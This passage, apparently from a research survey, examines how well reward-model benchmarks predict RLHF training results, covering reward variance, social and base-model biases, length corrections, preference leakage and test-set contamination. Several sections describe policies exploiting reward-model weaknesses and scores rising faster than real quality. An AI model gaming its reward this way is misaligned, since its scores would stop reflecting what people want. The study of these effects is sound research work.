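Testing whether a benchmark predicts how well a reward model works in training requires training policies with different reward models and asking people which policies they prefer. Frick and colleagues did this with nine popular reward models, training every policy from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The policy wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored all the responses, and the team labelled the highest-scoring response to each prompt as chosen. They picked the rejected response at a random rank that was the same for every reward model. DPO then trained one policy on each reward model's pairs. Since everything else was the same, differences between the nine policies came from the reward models or from chance. The team put the policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024 and collected 12,190 votes from users who could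 not see the policies' names until they had voted.

The best policy, trained with Athene-RM-70B, had an Arena score of 1216, compared with 1178 for the starting model. On the usual Arena scale, this means that people would prefer the trained policy to the starting model about 55% of the time. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the starting model, although the differences were within the margin of error. Those four were trained with two Skywork models, InternLM2-20B, and Nemotron-4-340B, the largest reward model in the experiment. Training with the smaller InternLM2-7B produced the third-best policy.

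In this group, reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce slightly worse policies. Accuracy on PPE's human votes was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.77 with the policies' Arena scores. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues judged each reward model by its weaker prompt categories instead of its average. They suggest that a policy in training can exploit any area where the reward model is weak.

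These figures are encouraging for PPE but not very firm. With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The team also examined many combinations of metric and domain, and the highest of so many correlations tends to be lower in a new experiment. The negative result for RewardBench is also limited by sample size, and the team chose the reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores. Among models that all score well, a benchmark may predict little even if it reliably separates good models from bad ones.

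Other work has also found weak links between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy trained with it. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of different sizes and found that their RewardBench scores were only weakly related to training results. *R-Align* (2026) studied LLM judges that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. On HelpSteer3, a public set of human preferences, verdict accuracy correlated at 0.366 with training results, while the paper's own score, which also assesses the reasons, reached 0.947. A judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, which a policy can then learn to exploit. But a new metric usually performs well in the paper that proposes it, so this one needs an independent test.

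*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* reports that, in seven of eight matched settings, the judge that did worse on a fixed set of pairs produced the better policy. If both judges were equally likely to produce the better policy in each setting and the settings were independent, the weaker judge would do so in at least seven of the eight about 4% of the time. The paper studies LLM judges, so the result may not carry over to reward models that output a single score.

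### Reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when a reward model, however accurate, gives similar scores to all the responses the policy is likely to write.

They call the spread of these scores the reward variance. For one prompt x, it is

Var(r) = ½ × average of (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

where y and y′ are two responses drawn independently from the policy. Accuracy depends only on which of two responses scores higher. Variance depends on how far apart the scores are, so a reward model can have perfect accuracy and almost no variance.

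Suppose a policy has three equally likely answers to a prompt, from worst to best. Reward model X scores them 0.50, 0.52 and 0.54, and reward model Y scores them 0, 1.0 and 0.8. X orders all three pairs correctly, while Y gets one wrong. But the variance of Y's scores is 0.187, which is 700 times the variance of X's scores (0.00027).

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of a response according to how far its reward lies above the average. With X, every response is close to the average, so the policy hardly changes. Razin and colleagues also show that the update can't quickly grow larger, because the higher derivatives of the training objective are small too. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

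(reward variance)^(−1/3)

with the variance averaged over the training prompts. A 700-fold difference in variance makes this minimum time about nine times longer for X than for Y. The bound applies to any reward one wants to raise, including the true one.

Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by ten would increase their variance a hundredfold, so variances can be compared only when the reward models share a scale. Razin and colleagues therefore normalize the scores first. Even then, a reward model can have low variance if it separates good responses from bad ones in general but gives similar scores to the responses a particular policy tends to generate.

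The paper derives two further results for a simplified policy in which every possible response has its own adjustable parameter. First, a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower at raising the true reward than an almost completely inaccurate one. Second, a reward model that trains one policy quickly can train another very slowly, even if both start with the same true reward, because the policies produce different responses. If this holds for real language models, no benchmark that ignores the policy can correctly rank reward models as training signals for every policy.

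### Testing the theory with ArmoRM as the truth

Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM as the true reward in their main experiment because they needed one they could compute. They relabelled part of UltraFeedback with its scores and trained five proxies on different mixtures of data. One mixture contained only pairs of responses written by the starting policy, a Pythia model with 2.8B parameters, while another contained only UltraFeedback's own responses, which came from other models. They also made a compressed copy of ArmoRM that kept the order of all responses but moved their scores closer together.

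| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, all pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The team then trained the policy against each reward for six passes through the prompts. The compressed ArmoRM raised the true reward, which is the original ArmoRM's score, much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes, training on a proxy even raised the true reward faster than training on ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could fall.

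After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations cover only six reward models, and the negative correlations depend partly on the compressed ArmoRM, which the team built to be accurate and slow.

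The five ordinary proxies had the same ranking by variance as by accuracy on the policy's responses, so comparing them can't by itself show which of the two made training faster. The evidence that variance matters separately comes from ArmoRM and its compressed copy. The five proxies do show that accuracy on responses the policy didn't write is a poor guide, since the proxy that was most accurate on UltraFeedback's responses was the least accurate on the policy's own.

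Using ArmoRM as the truth limits what the experiment can show about people's preferences. An accuracy of 100% here means perfect agreement with ArmoRM, which matches only 60.6% of the human votes in PPE. The team found similar results with a different reward model as the truth, so the results are less likely to depend on ArmoRM's quirks. But as in other gold-model experiments, no one asked people whether the policies had improved.

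A further experiment used four public reward models, with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9, and several starting policies from the Pythia and Llama families. The reward model that gave the largest gain in true reward differed from one policy to another. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest RewardBench score, had the highest variance for every policy. High variance speeds up training, and the reward it assigned rose the most. This gain did not carry over to the true reward because its scores were inaccurate.

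### When RewardBench 2 predicts results

The variance argument does not apply to best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n sampling. A benchmark based on accuracy should therefore predict best-of-n performance well, as *RewardBench 2* does.

*RewardBench 2* used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained with supervised fine-tuning, to generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. For each of 113 reward models, it then calculated the test performance of the responses that the reward model scored highest. Average performance had a correlation of 0.87 with the *RewardBench 2* score. Factuality was the most predictive domain in the benchmark, and the mathematics domain was especially good at predicting results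 in mathematics and coding.

One condition is that the 16 responses differ in quality. The team tried having three stronger models write the responses, but so many were correct that the reward model's choice mattered less. Even the results on different tests stopped correlating with one another, so the team kept the weaker model. The figure of 0.87 may be too optimistic for selecting among a strong model's responses.

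PPO results depend on how well the reward model matches the policy. The team trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with each of the 17 reward models it had built and reported the policies' average score on nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu base, matching prompts, reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
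| Tulu base, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama Instruct base | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 responses, but they hardly improved the policy under PPO, even when the team changed the KL penalty. Tulu and Llama Instruct both descend from the same Llama base model, so sharing a base model was not enough to make PPO work well. The best-of-16 and PPO columns average different tests, so scores can only be compared within a column.

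*RewardBench 2* does not report a correlation between benchmark score and policy performance for PPO, but one can calculate it from the individual results. Across the 12 reward models with a Tulu base and matching prompts, it is 0.88. Without the three trained on reversed labels, it is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with nine models. The benchmark can identify a reward model that would ruin a policy, but scores above about 50 are almost no help in predicting which one will train the best policy.

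The team advises copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and training a new one on the policy's own base, instead of downloading the existing one. This is awkward for public reward models, which can't share a base with every policy. But in other projects, reward models have worked with policies built on a different base. *Rufus-Air* improved a GLM policy with a Skywork model built on Qwen3, and in the experiment by Frick and colleagues, InternLM2-7B did well with a Llama policy. Those projects used GRPO and DPO, so the sensitivity to the reward model's base may be partly specific to PPO or to the Tulu setup. Low reward variance could also explain the sensitivity, but the PPO experiment did not measure variance.

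### Training signal or final scorer

Papers in this area often ask whether a reward model is "good" without saying for what. A reward model used as a training signal must distinguish between the responses one policy is likely to produce, even as that policy changes and exploits the model's errors. One used as a final scorer must correctly rank several policies based on their finished responses.

These requirements differ in how much reward variance matters. Dividing all of a reward model's scores by 100 makes an ordinary reinforcement learning run with the same settings very slow, but it doesn't change the order in a comparison of finished models. The compressed ArmoRM would work poorly for training, but it would give exactly the same win rates as the original.

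Some faults in a reward model, such as favoring its own model family, matter more for scoring than for training. *RewardBench 2* used reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen to rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Each group of reward models ranked answers from its own base model or a close relative somewhat higher than the other groups did. In training, all the responses come from one policy, so a fixed bonus for its family's style cancels out. But when a researcher compares a Llama policy with a Qwen policy, a reward model built on Llama would give that bonus only to the Llama policy.

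The experiments by Razin and colleagues, the PPO runs in *RewardBench 2* and the votes collected by Frick and colleagues all measure how good a reward model is as a training signal. The best-of-n results come closer to testing it as a yardstick, since they measure how well it picks good responses from a single policy, but they don't test whether it ranks different policies correctly.

Frick and colleagues also tested each reward model as a scorer, by measuring how well its ranking of PPE's 20 language models matched the human ranking. This had almost no correlation with how good a policy the reward model produced in training. They suggest that a ranking of whole models is too coarse a measure because it discards most of the information in the individual pairs. The result also means that we can't use their training results to determine which reward model would rank policies best.

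Five of the reward models in their experiment, or slightly later versions of them, also appear in the study by Gera and colleagues, which compared reward models' rankings of 63 systems with human rankings.

| Reward model | RewardBench (%) | Match with human ranking of systems (τ) | Arena score of the policy it trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 90.4 | 0.80 | 1189 |
| Skywork 8B | 93.1 | 0.79 | 1176 |
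| OffsetBias 8B | 89.0 | 0.77 | 1200 |
| InternLM2 7B | – | 0.73 | 1204 |
| InternLM2 20B | 90.2 | 0.73 | 1173 |

The Skywork row combines two versions, with v0.1 in the last column and v0.2 in the others. Skywork 8B was among the better models at ranking systems, but the policy trained with it was no better than the starting model. InternLM2-7B ranked systems less well, and the policy trained with it was the best of the five. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, but the table gives no reason to choose or reject a final scorer based on how well it works in training.

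The weak link between accuracy and training results is therefore not in itself evidence for or against reference reward models. The human rankings used by Gera and colleagues are the most relevant evidence, but they cover systems that differ far more than versions of one model trained with two RLHF methods would.

The nine policies that Frick and colleagues trained would make a more realistic test. They share a starting point, thousands of people have voted on them, and the best would beat the worst only about 56% of the time. A researcher could have a reward model score the policies' answers to the same prompts, leaving out the policy trained with that reward model, and check whether the scores rank the policies in the same order as the human votes.

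## Whose preferences and which biases a shared reward model carries

A reward model that ranked Frick's nine policies exactly as Chatbot Arena users did would be a good stand-in for those users, but other people may want something else from an answer. Every reference reward model has this limit, because its scores depend on who labelled the data, what instructions they followed and which base model the developers started from. Studies that use the same reward model also share the biases that come from these choices.

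### From annotators to a score

Developers first decide what they want from a response, often some mix of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and write guidelines. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) points out that crowdworkers must then interpret those guidelines. The guidelines settle some disputes in advance. An annotator told to put safety first will mark a refusal as better, even if she would have preferred an answer herself.

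The annotators vary a lot between reward models. OpenAI's summarization model learned from about 80 contractors, PickScore from the users of one app, and UltraRM largely from GPT-4. Some teams, including AlpacaFarm's, keep only annotators who mostly agree with the researchers, which removes careless workers but also careful ones with different tastes. Skywork's models combine several public datasets, so their scores mix different annotators and instructions. Christian and colleagues add that poor documentation makes it hard to trace a reward model's behaviour to particular choices its developers made.

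A reward model trained on the preferences of a narrow group of annotators can misjudge text from other people. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models on matched texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. The models were on average 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences on the African American Language texts, and they often gave those texts lower scores. The team names unrepresentative sampling of annotators as one way such biases arise. If such a model is used to compare RLHF methods, a method that teaches a policy to answer in the user's own dialect could look worse than it is.

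In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) used seven public reward models, including UltraRM and a Beaver model, to score every possible answer to 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys. Elle converted the scores into shares with the softmax function, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two options, and compared these shares with the answers of 60 demographic groups to see whose opinions the models score highest. The models ranked the groups similarly, with an average correlation of 0.67 between models. Their scores came closest to the answers of people from the American South with less formal education. Elle found no evidence that prompts describing a target group could steer the scores away from such biases.

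Agreement among seven models suggests a bias that a second reward model would not reveal, but some of that agreement may come from the method. If a reward model's scores for the answers are close together, softmax gives nearly equal shares, which will resemble the answers of any group whose members disagree. Groups with more extreme political views, who presumably answer more alike, did rank low. The absolute level of agreement is even harder to interpret because it depends on the scale of the scores. Softmax turns scores of 1 and 0 into shares of 73% and 27%, but scores of 10 and 0 into almost 100% and 0%.

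### One score for people who disagree

Suppose 60 of 100 annotators always want a short answer to a certain kind of question, and the other 40 always want a detailed one. The prompts don't reveal which kind of person is asking. If every annotator's label goes into the training data, the Bradley–Terry model fits best when the short answer scores higher by

log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

The reward model would learn the same difference from 100 people who have no firm preference and each pick the short answer 60% of the time. The score therefore can't show whether there are two groups or a single indecisive one. If the developers instead take a majority vote on each pair, every label favours the short answer and the 40 people have no influence. Training then widens the score gap for as long as it runs.

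Suppose a researcher uses the first of these reward models to compare three methods. The detailed answer scores 0 and the short one scores 0.41.

| Method | People who get the answer they want | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the short answer | 60% | 0.41 |
| Gives each person the length they want | 100% | 0.24 |
| Always gives the detailed answer | 40% | 0 |

The method that satisfies every user ranks second under the shared reward model, and testing on more prompts won't change that. To satisfy everyone, the method must use information about the user, perhaps from earlier conversations, that the reward model never receives.

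*Personalized RewardBench* tests how well reward models choose answers for individuals. It has 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each with a list of points the asker wanted covered. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covers the points and one that avoids them. Human raters gave both kinds high marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness (4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for the first kind, 4.3 to 4.7 for the second). On the personal points, the first kind averaged about 4.9 and the second about 1.5.

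Without the list or the person's history, the highest accuracy on any of the three topics was 75.9%, from Gemini 3 Flash as an LLM judge. The best ordinary reward model, InternLM2-7B, reached 75.0%. When Gemini also received the list, it chose correctly 98% to 99% of the time. The team attributes the better-than-chance results to overlap between what one person wants and what most people want. The rejected answers were also a little worse in general, which probably helped. Adding the person's history to the prompt lowered accuracy, because ordinary reward models have not learned to use it.

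The paper also claims that its benchmark predicts how useful a reward model will be, but the evidence is weak. The team used six reward models for best-of-16 sampling and PPO, and had an LLM judge check the results against the personal points. Benchmark accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with the best-of-16 results and 0.37 with the PPO results. Two older personalized test sets did worse, at 0.03 to 0.14. With only six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. InternLM2-1.8B had the lowest accuracy of the six and the second-best results in both experiments. The PPO runs also used a very small policy and no KL penalty, and two of the six policies ended up worse than they started.

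### The words that score highest

Christian and colleagues looked for biases in ten public reward models by scoring every token in each model's vocabulary as a response to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2.

Forms of "love" took most of the top places with a small Gemma-based model, while a Llama-based model from the same developer ranked "freedom" first. More worryingly, the Gemma-based model ranked "blacks" near the bottom, among slurs and words for violence. The Llama-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code, but "homosexuals" was second from last. The team suspects that these words appear unusually often in unsafe or rejected training responses, and that the reward models therefore learned to penalize the words themselves.

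To compare the scores with human judgements, the team used EloEverything, a website where visitors had made about 1.8 million choices between pairs drawn from about 7,500 things, people and concepts. The reward models' rankings had an average Kendall's τ of 0.29 with the human ranking and 0.55 with one another. This means a reward model ordered about 65% of pairs as people did and about 78% as another reward model did. Visitors ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the reward models ranked it 6,591st on average.

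The website's visitors are not a representative sample, they saw pictures, and one-word answers are very different from the responses these models normally score. The low scores for identity terms could still affect a comparison of methods. For instance, on questions about discrimination, a method whose answers name the affected groups could score lower than one whose answers are vague.

More common words also tended to score higher. This is partly because positive words are more common, but after the team controlled for sentiment, the effect remained in two to eight of the ten models, depending on the prompt. The preference task doesn't require rewarding common words, and the team suspects the tendency comes from the base models, which learn how often words occur.

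### What the base model adds

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested the base model's influence directly. They used a psychologists' list of agency words, such as "success" and "skills", and communion words, such as "love" and "friends". Across 27 variants of the "greatest thing" prompt, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for prompts about the worst thing. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

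The same difference exists before any reward training. The team calculated how much more probable each word is under Llama than under Gemma, in the way that DPO turns a ratio of two policies' probabilities into a reward. With p and q as the probabilities under Gemma and Llama, the score was

½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

The first factor keeps words that neither model would use from dominating the list. "Freedom" had the highest score, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models the team tried.

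The team then trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model on the same 77,000 Skywork pairs with identical settings. The gap between them was widest at the start, narrowed for about the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant. In runs with other amounts of data, the two came close together after about 100,000 pairs, but a Qwen-based model still differed from both after that many. Two existing models had a large gap even after 630,000 pairs, though their developers had trained them with a method meant to preserve some of the base model's abilities.

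By this measure, Skywork's v0.2 models, trained on about 80,000 pairs, probably still carry some of their base model's values. Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained on about 26 million pairs and may carry less of them, but the team didn't test it.

### Five popular reward models on social bias

RewardBench scores give little information about biases like these. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested their five reward models, and the larger pool of 27, on safety, morality, ethics and social bias. The five did well on tests with right answers. They preferred the safe response in 84% to 92% of pairs and the action that follows a social norm in 88% to 95%. Their accuracy on ethical judgements was lower, at 70% to 75%, but depended heavily on the prompt. On one set of everyday moral judgements, adding an instruction raised INF-ORM 70B's accuracy from 39% to almost 100%.

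Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested for bias with StereoSet and WinoGender. Each StereoSet item gives a short context and three possible continuations: a stereotype, its opposite and an irrelevant sentence. WinoGender has sets of sentences about people in various occupations, and the sentences in each set differ only in the pronoun. Ghazaryan and Dönmez report log-odds, which are shown as percentages in the table.

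| Reward model | RewardBench | Anti-stereotype scored above stereotype | Stereotype scored above irrelevant sentence | Female version scored above male |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM 70B | 95.0 | 47.5% | 91.0% | 46.7% |
| Skywork 8B v0.2 | 92.8 | 49.1% | 87.0% | 26.7% |
| ArmoRM 8B | 90.5 | 45.7% | 86.6% | 50.8% |
| InternLM2 7B | 87.6 | 59.2% | 44.2% | 60.4% |
| Eurus 7B | 83.2 | 44.7% | 94.7% | 64.6% |

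Skywork's nearly neutral 49.1% is an average of opposite biases. The model gave the stereotype the higher score in 64% of pairs about gender and 58% of pairs about professions, but favoured the anti-stereotype in 57% of pairs about race and 60% of pairs about religion. ArmoRM's measured gender bias depended heavily on the test. It had no measurable lean on WinoGender, but on StereoSet it favoured gender stereotypes in 67% of pairs, more than any of the other four models.

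InternLM2-7B, which seems to avoid stereotypes best, scored the irrelevant sentence above the coherent stereotype more often than not. Used as a yardstick, it could reward methods for producing irrelevant text. This result also depends on the prompt. When the prompt included an explicit instruction to continue the text, InternLM2 favoured the coherent sentence 87% of the time and no longer preferred anti-stereotypes.

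Across the 24 models with published RewardBench scores, a higher score went with better accuracy on the tests with right answers (correlation 0.80) and with fewer racial and religious stereotypes (0.56 and 0.52). The correlation for gender stereotypes was −0.37, which could be chance, and the correlation for the size of the WinoGender lean was −0.09. A higher benchmark score therefore does not always mean less bias. The correlations for race and religion also disappeared among models with the same base, so the base model may explain them better than general quality does.

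The five reward models are not independent of each other. INF-ORM's training data derives from Skywork's, and INF-ORM, Skywork and ArmoRM all use Llama 3 or 3.1 as a base. Agreement between INF-ORM and Skywork therefore only weakly confirms a result.

A second reward model helps with some biases more than others. Among the 16 dedicated reward models in the pool, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes on StereoSet and none favoured the opposite, so switching to another model would probably leave that bias in place. On WinoGender, six favoured the male version and four the female one, so a second model could easily reveal the first one's bias.

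### Correcting for length and style

Length and formatting are easier to correct for than social bias because a program can count them. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example of length and formatting bias in FsfairX, a public Llama-based reward model. When scoring explanations of why leaves change colour in autumn, FsfairX gave a brief, correct answer −3.05 and a longer one that used bold text and invented an "autumn hormone" a slightly higher −3.03.

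Their method changes the reward model's internal activity while it scores a response, without retraining it. They counted five features in a set of responses: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words repeated from the prompt. They then found the neurons whose activity rises or falls most closely with each feature. The method holds these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values. With this change, the correct answer about leaves scored higher.

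Shinoda and colleagues compared their method with two simpler corrections for length. One subtracts 0.001 points per character, so 500 extra characters lower the score by half a point. The other uses regression to estimate how much of each score comes from length and subtracts that amount. The table shows FsfairX's accuracy in percent, on RewardBench in the first two columns and on RM-Bench in the last two.

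| Correction | Better answer is longer | Better answer is shorter | Better answer has more style | Better answer is plainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 49.8 |
| Neuron edit | 95.3 | 78.0 | 89.0 | 49.0 |
| Length penalty | 93.5 | 85.1 | 82.4 | 59.6 |
| Regression | 93.5 | 86.0 | 59.6 | 80.1 |

The paper emphasizes that the neuron edit avoids a trade-off, since it doesn't lower accuracy when the better answer is longer or more stylish. But on this model it hardly reduced the bias. The length penalty reduced it much more, with a moderate trade-off. Regression reduced the length bias on RewardBench but overcorrected on RM-Bench, where the reward model then favoured plain answers. The neuron edit worked somewhat better on a smaller reward model, raising its accuracy on the plainer answers from 45.7% to 47.6%.

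The edit looked more useful when the reward models labelled training data. A Llama policy trained with DPO on labels from the edited FsfairX had a win rate of 51.2% on AlpacaEval, compared with 49.7% for the original labels and 46.9% for the length penalty. On the version of AlpacaEval that adjusts for length, the penalty scored higher than the edit, 44.0% to 39.5%.

For a yardstick, any of these corrections creates a new scorer, so a paper has to publish the exact settings along with the scores.

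### Shared and private yardsticks

A reward model's bias distorts a comparison only when the methods being compared differ in the trait the model favours. When they do, every study that uses the same reward model repeats the error.

Suppose ten teams test a method that makes answers longer and slightly worse. If each team uses its own reward model, and some of these models overrate length while others underrate it, some teams will report an improvement and others a decline, so readers will see that the result is disputed. If all ten use one public model that overrates length, they may all report an improvement, which will look like a well-replicated finding. Further studies with the same model will make this mistaken conclusion look better supported.

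Private reward models vary less than they do in this example. Many developers start from the same few base models and public datasets, so their reward models probably share some biases. The 12 reward models that favour gender stereotypes came from different developers, but their errors would not average out across ten papers.

The best argument for a public yardstick is that outsiders can find its faults. Christian and colleagues could score a whole vocabulary, and Shinoda and colleagues could edit individual neurons, because they had the weights. Once researchers know about a bias, they can often work around it. Someone comparing methods with Skywork 8B, for example, could score each response twice, once with the pronouns swapped, and average the two scores. If a team publishes its policies' responses, others can rescore them years later with a corrected model.

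This only works for biases that someone has looked for, and some are hard to remove even then. A program can swap pronouns or count characters, but it can't easily determine whether a low score for a sentence about Black people reflects a bad answer or the bias. Researchers can at least set such prompts aside and have human judges check them. With a private reward model, readers wouldn't know which prompts to check.

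## How methods become tuned to the yardstick, and what limits it

A reward model has the biases described so far from release, but another problem develops as researchers work with it. They train on its scores and use them to choose settings and build datasets, and their methods gradually come to fit that model. The scores then rise faster than the responses improve.

### Training on the scorer

The clearest case of tuning to the yardstick is a policy whose training reward is also its test score, as with DanceGRPO and HPS v2.1. Another example is the ARGS experiments by Wang, Lin and colleagues, where the reward rose while GPT-4 came to prefer the unsteered responses.

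Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured a closely related problem, in which the same language model writes the training data and later acts as the judge. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, and fine-tuned a copy of the same student model on each set of answers. The teacher models then judged the students' responses in pairs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

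Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is a fifth higher, so the excess is 20%. The leakage score is the average of this excess over the two students, and the table averages that score over the two benchmarks.

| Teachers acting as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
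|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If the students are equally good and the judges equally biased, a score of 27.9% means each student wins about 64% of the time when its own teacher is the judge and 36% when the other teacher is. An error of that size would invalidate most comparisons of RLHF methods.

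The measure only compares two judges with each other, so a preference they share cancels out. The scores near zero therefore do not show that GPT-4o and Llama judge fairly.

The smallest students showed the most leakage. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mostly pick up features that recur often, such as formatting. Leakage also grew with the share of training data that came from the judge's model. These students learned only from the judge's writing. A policy trained on a reward model's scores learns the scorer's preferences directly, which would probably inflate its results at least as much, but this experiment doesn't test that.

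### Choosing settings by score

A method can also become tuned to a scorer through its settings. *SimPO* (2024) is a useful example because it documents its tuning unusually well. SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token, so unlike DPO it needs no copy of the starting policy, and it requires a minimum gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The team tuned SimPO and eight rival methods and reported the best result for each rival. The published search ranges allow 48 combinations of settings for SimPO and 12 for DPO. The account of the tuning mentions no separate validation set, so the benchmark scores may have guided the choice of settings.

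The tuning was still a service to the field, since the team suspects that earlier papers had tuned their baselines too little. But picking the best of many scores has a predictable cost. If 20 settings are equally good and their errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest score lies on average 1.87 standard errors above its true value. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so near a win rate of 50% one standard error is

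√(0.5 × 0.5 / 805) = 1.76 percentage points

and the winner looks about 3.3 points better than it is. The standard deviations that the SimPO team reports for AlpacaEval 2 are somewhat smaller, 0.7 to 1.4 points, which would make the excess at most about 2.6 points.

In practice the errors are not independent, because all 20 settings answer the same prompts. A set of prompts that happens to suit the starting policy raises every setting's score together. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two settings, the expected excess becomes

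1.87 × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.75, the 3.3 points shrink to about 1.6. Checkpoints from a single training run probably have a high ρ, so choosing among them inflates the score less than choosing among very different settings.

But sharing prompts also makes the comparison with a baseline more precise by the same factor, so the winner's excess is 1.32 standard errors of the difference, whatever ρ is. Suppose a researcher compares the best of 20 equally good settings with one untuned baseline of the same quality, using an ordinary test for a single pair. The researcher will find a significant improvement about one time in five, rather than the one time in 40 they would expect.

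Giving the baseline the same number of tries removes most of this advantage, because both winners then look too good by about the same amount. If SimPO had 48 tries and DPO had 12, the extra tries would inflate SimPO's lead by about 0.6 standard errors, or less than a point. SimPO led the best rival by 3.6 to 4.8 points on AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for answer length, so lucky selection is unlikely to explain the whole lead.

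SimPO's lead over DPO shrank when another team retrained the methods. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, followed SimPO's training setup on the same Llama 3 base model, where SimPO had originally beaten DPO by 3.8 points, 22.0% to 18.2%. In the new runs, SimPO won by 0.5 points on that model and trailed by 0.4 on Qwen3-8B. Selection would produce a drop like this, but so would less careful tuning of SimPO by a team promoting its own method.

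Qu and colleagues chose their method's settings more cautiously. They used part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data to find a promising range of target values before the main AlpacaEval 2 evaluation. Later, they ran the finished models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 graded conversations, without further tuning. The range still contained three of the eight target values they tried on AlpacaEval 2, so they had a little room to choose among them based on those results.

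Later papers can inherit a lucky choice from earlier ones. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) takes its baselines from SimPO's released models and tests them on the same benchmarks SimPO used: AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. If some of those models do well partly because they suit these prompts, that advantage carries over to the new comparison. The error would be on the cautious side here, because it would make the new method's rivals look stronger.

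Selection also favours settings that suit the scorer's biases, such as a taste for long answers, and adding prompts doesn't prevent this.

Developers of reward models also select by score. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, compared eight loss functions by RewardBench score. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss scored highest at 93.8, and the next best scored 93.7. After the release, they filtered their training data further and raised their 27B model's score to 96.3, then to 96.8 by adding some pairs. They decided not to publish those versions yet because they could not tell whether the higher scores meant better rewards or overfitting to the benchmark.

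### Overlap with the test data

The first Skywork preference dataset also overlapped with RewardBench. The RewardBench team told Skywork's developers that about 5,000 prompts from one source, Magpie Ultra, might match prompts in the benchmark. The team suspected that Llama 3.1 405B, which generated Magpie Ultra, had seen the benchmark prompts in its own training, so the overlap could have arisen without anyone copying the test set on purpose.

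The Skywork team then used a script from the benchmark's maintainers to search for shared sequences of 7 to 13 words. They also checked two other public datasets that developers often use to train reward models.

| Training dataset | Its prompts that match RewardBench | RewardBench prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork v0.1 | 5,402 | 673 |
| Skywork v0.2 | 445 | 460 |
| Preference 700K | 15,349 | 800 |
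| Nectar | 2,394 | 381 |

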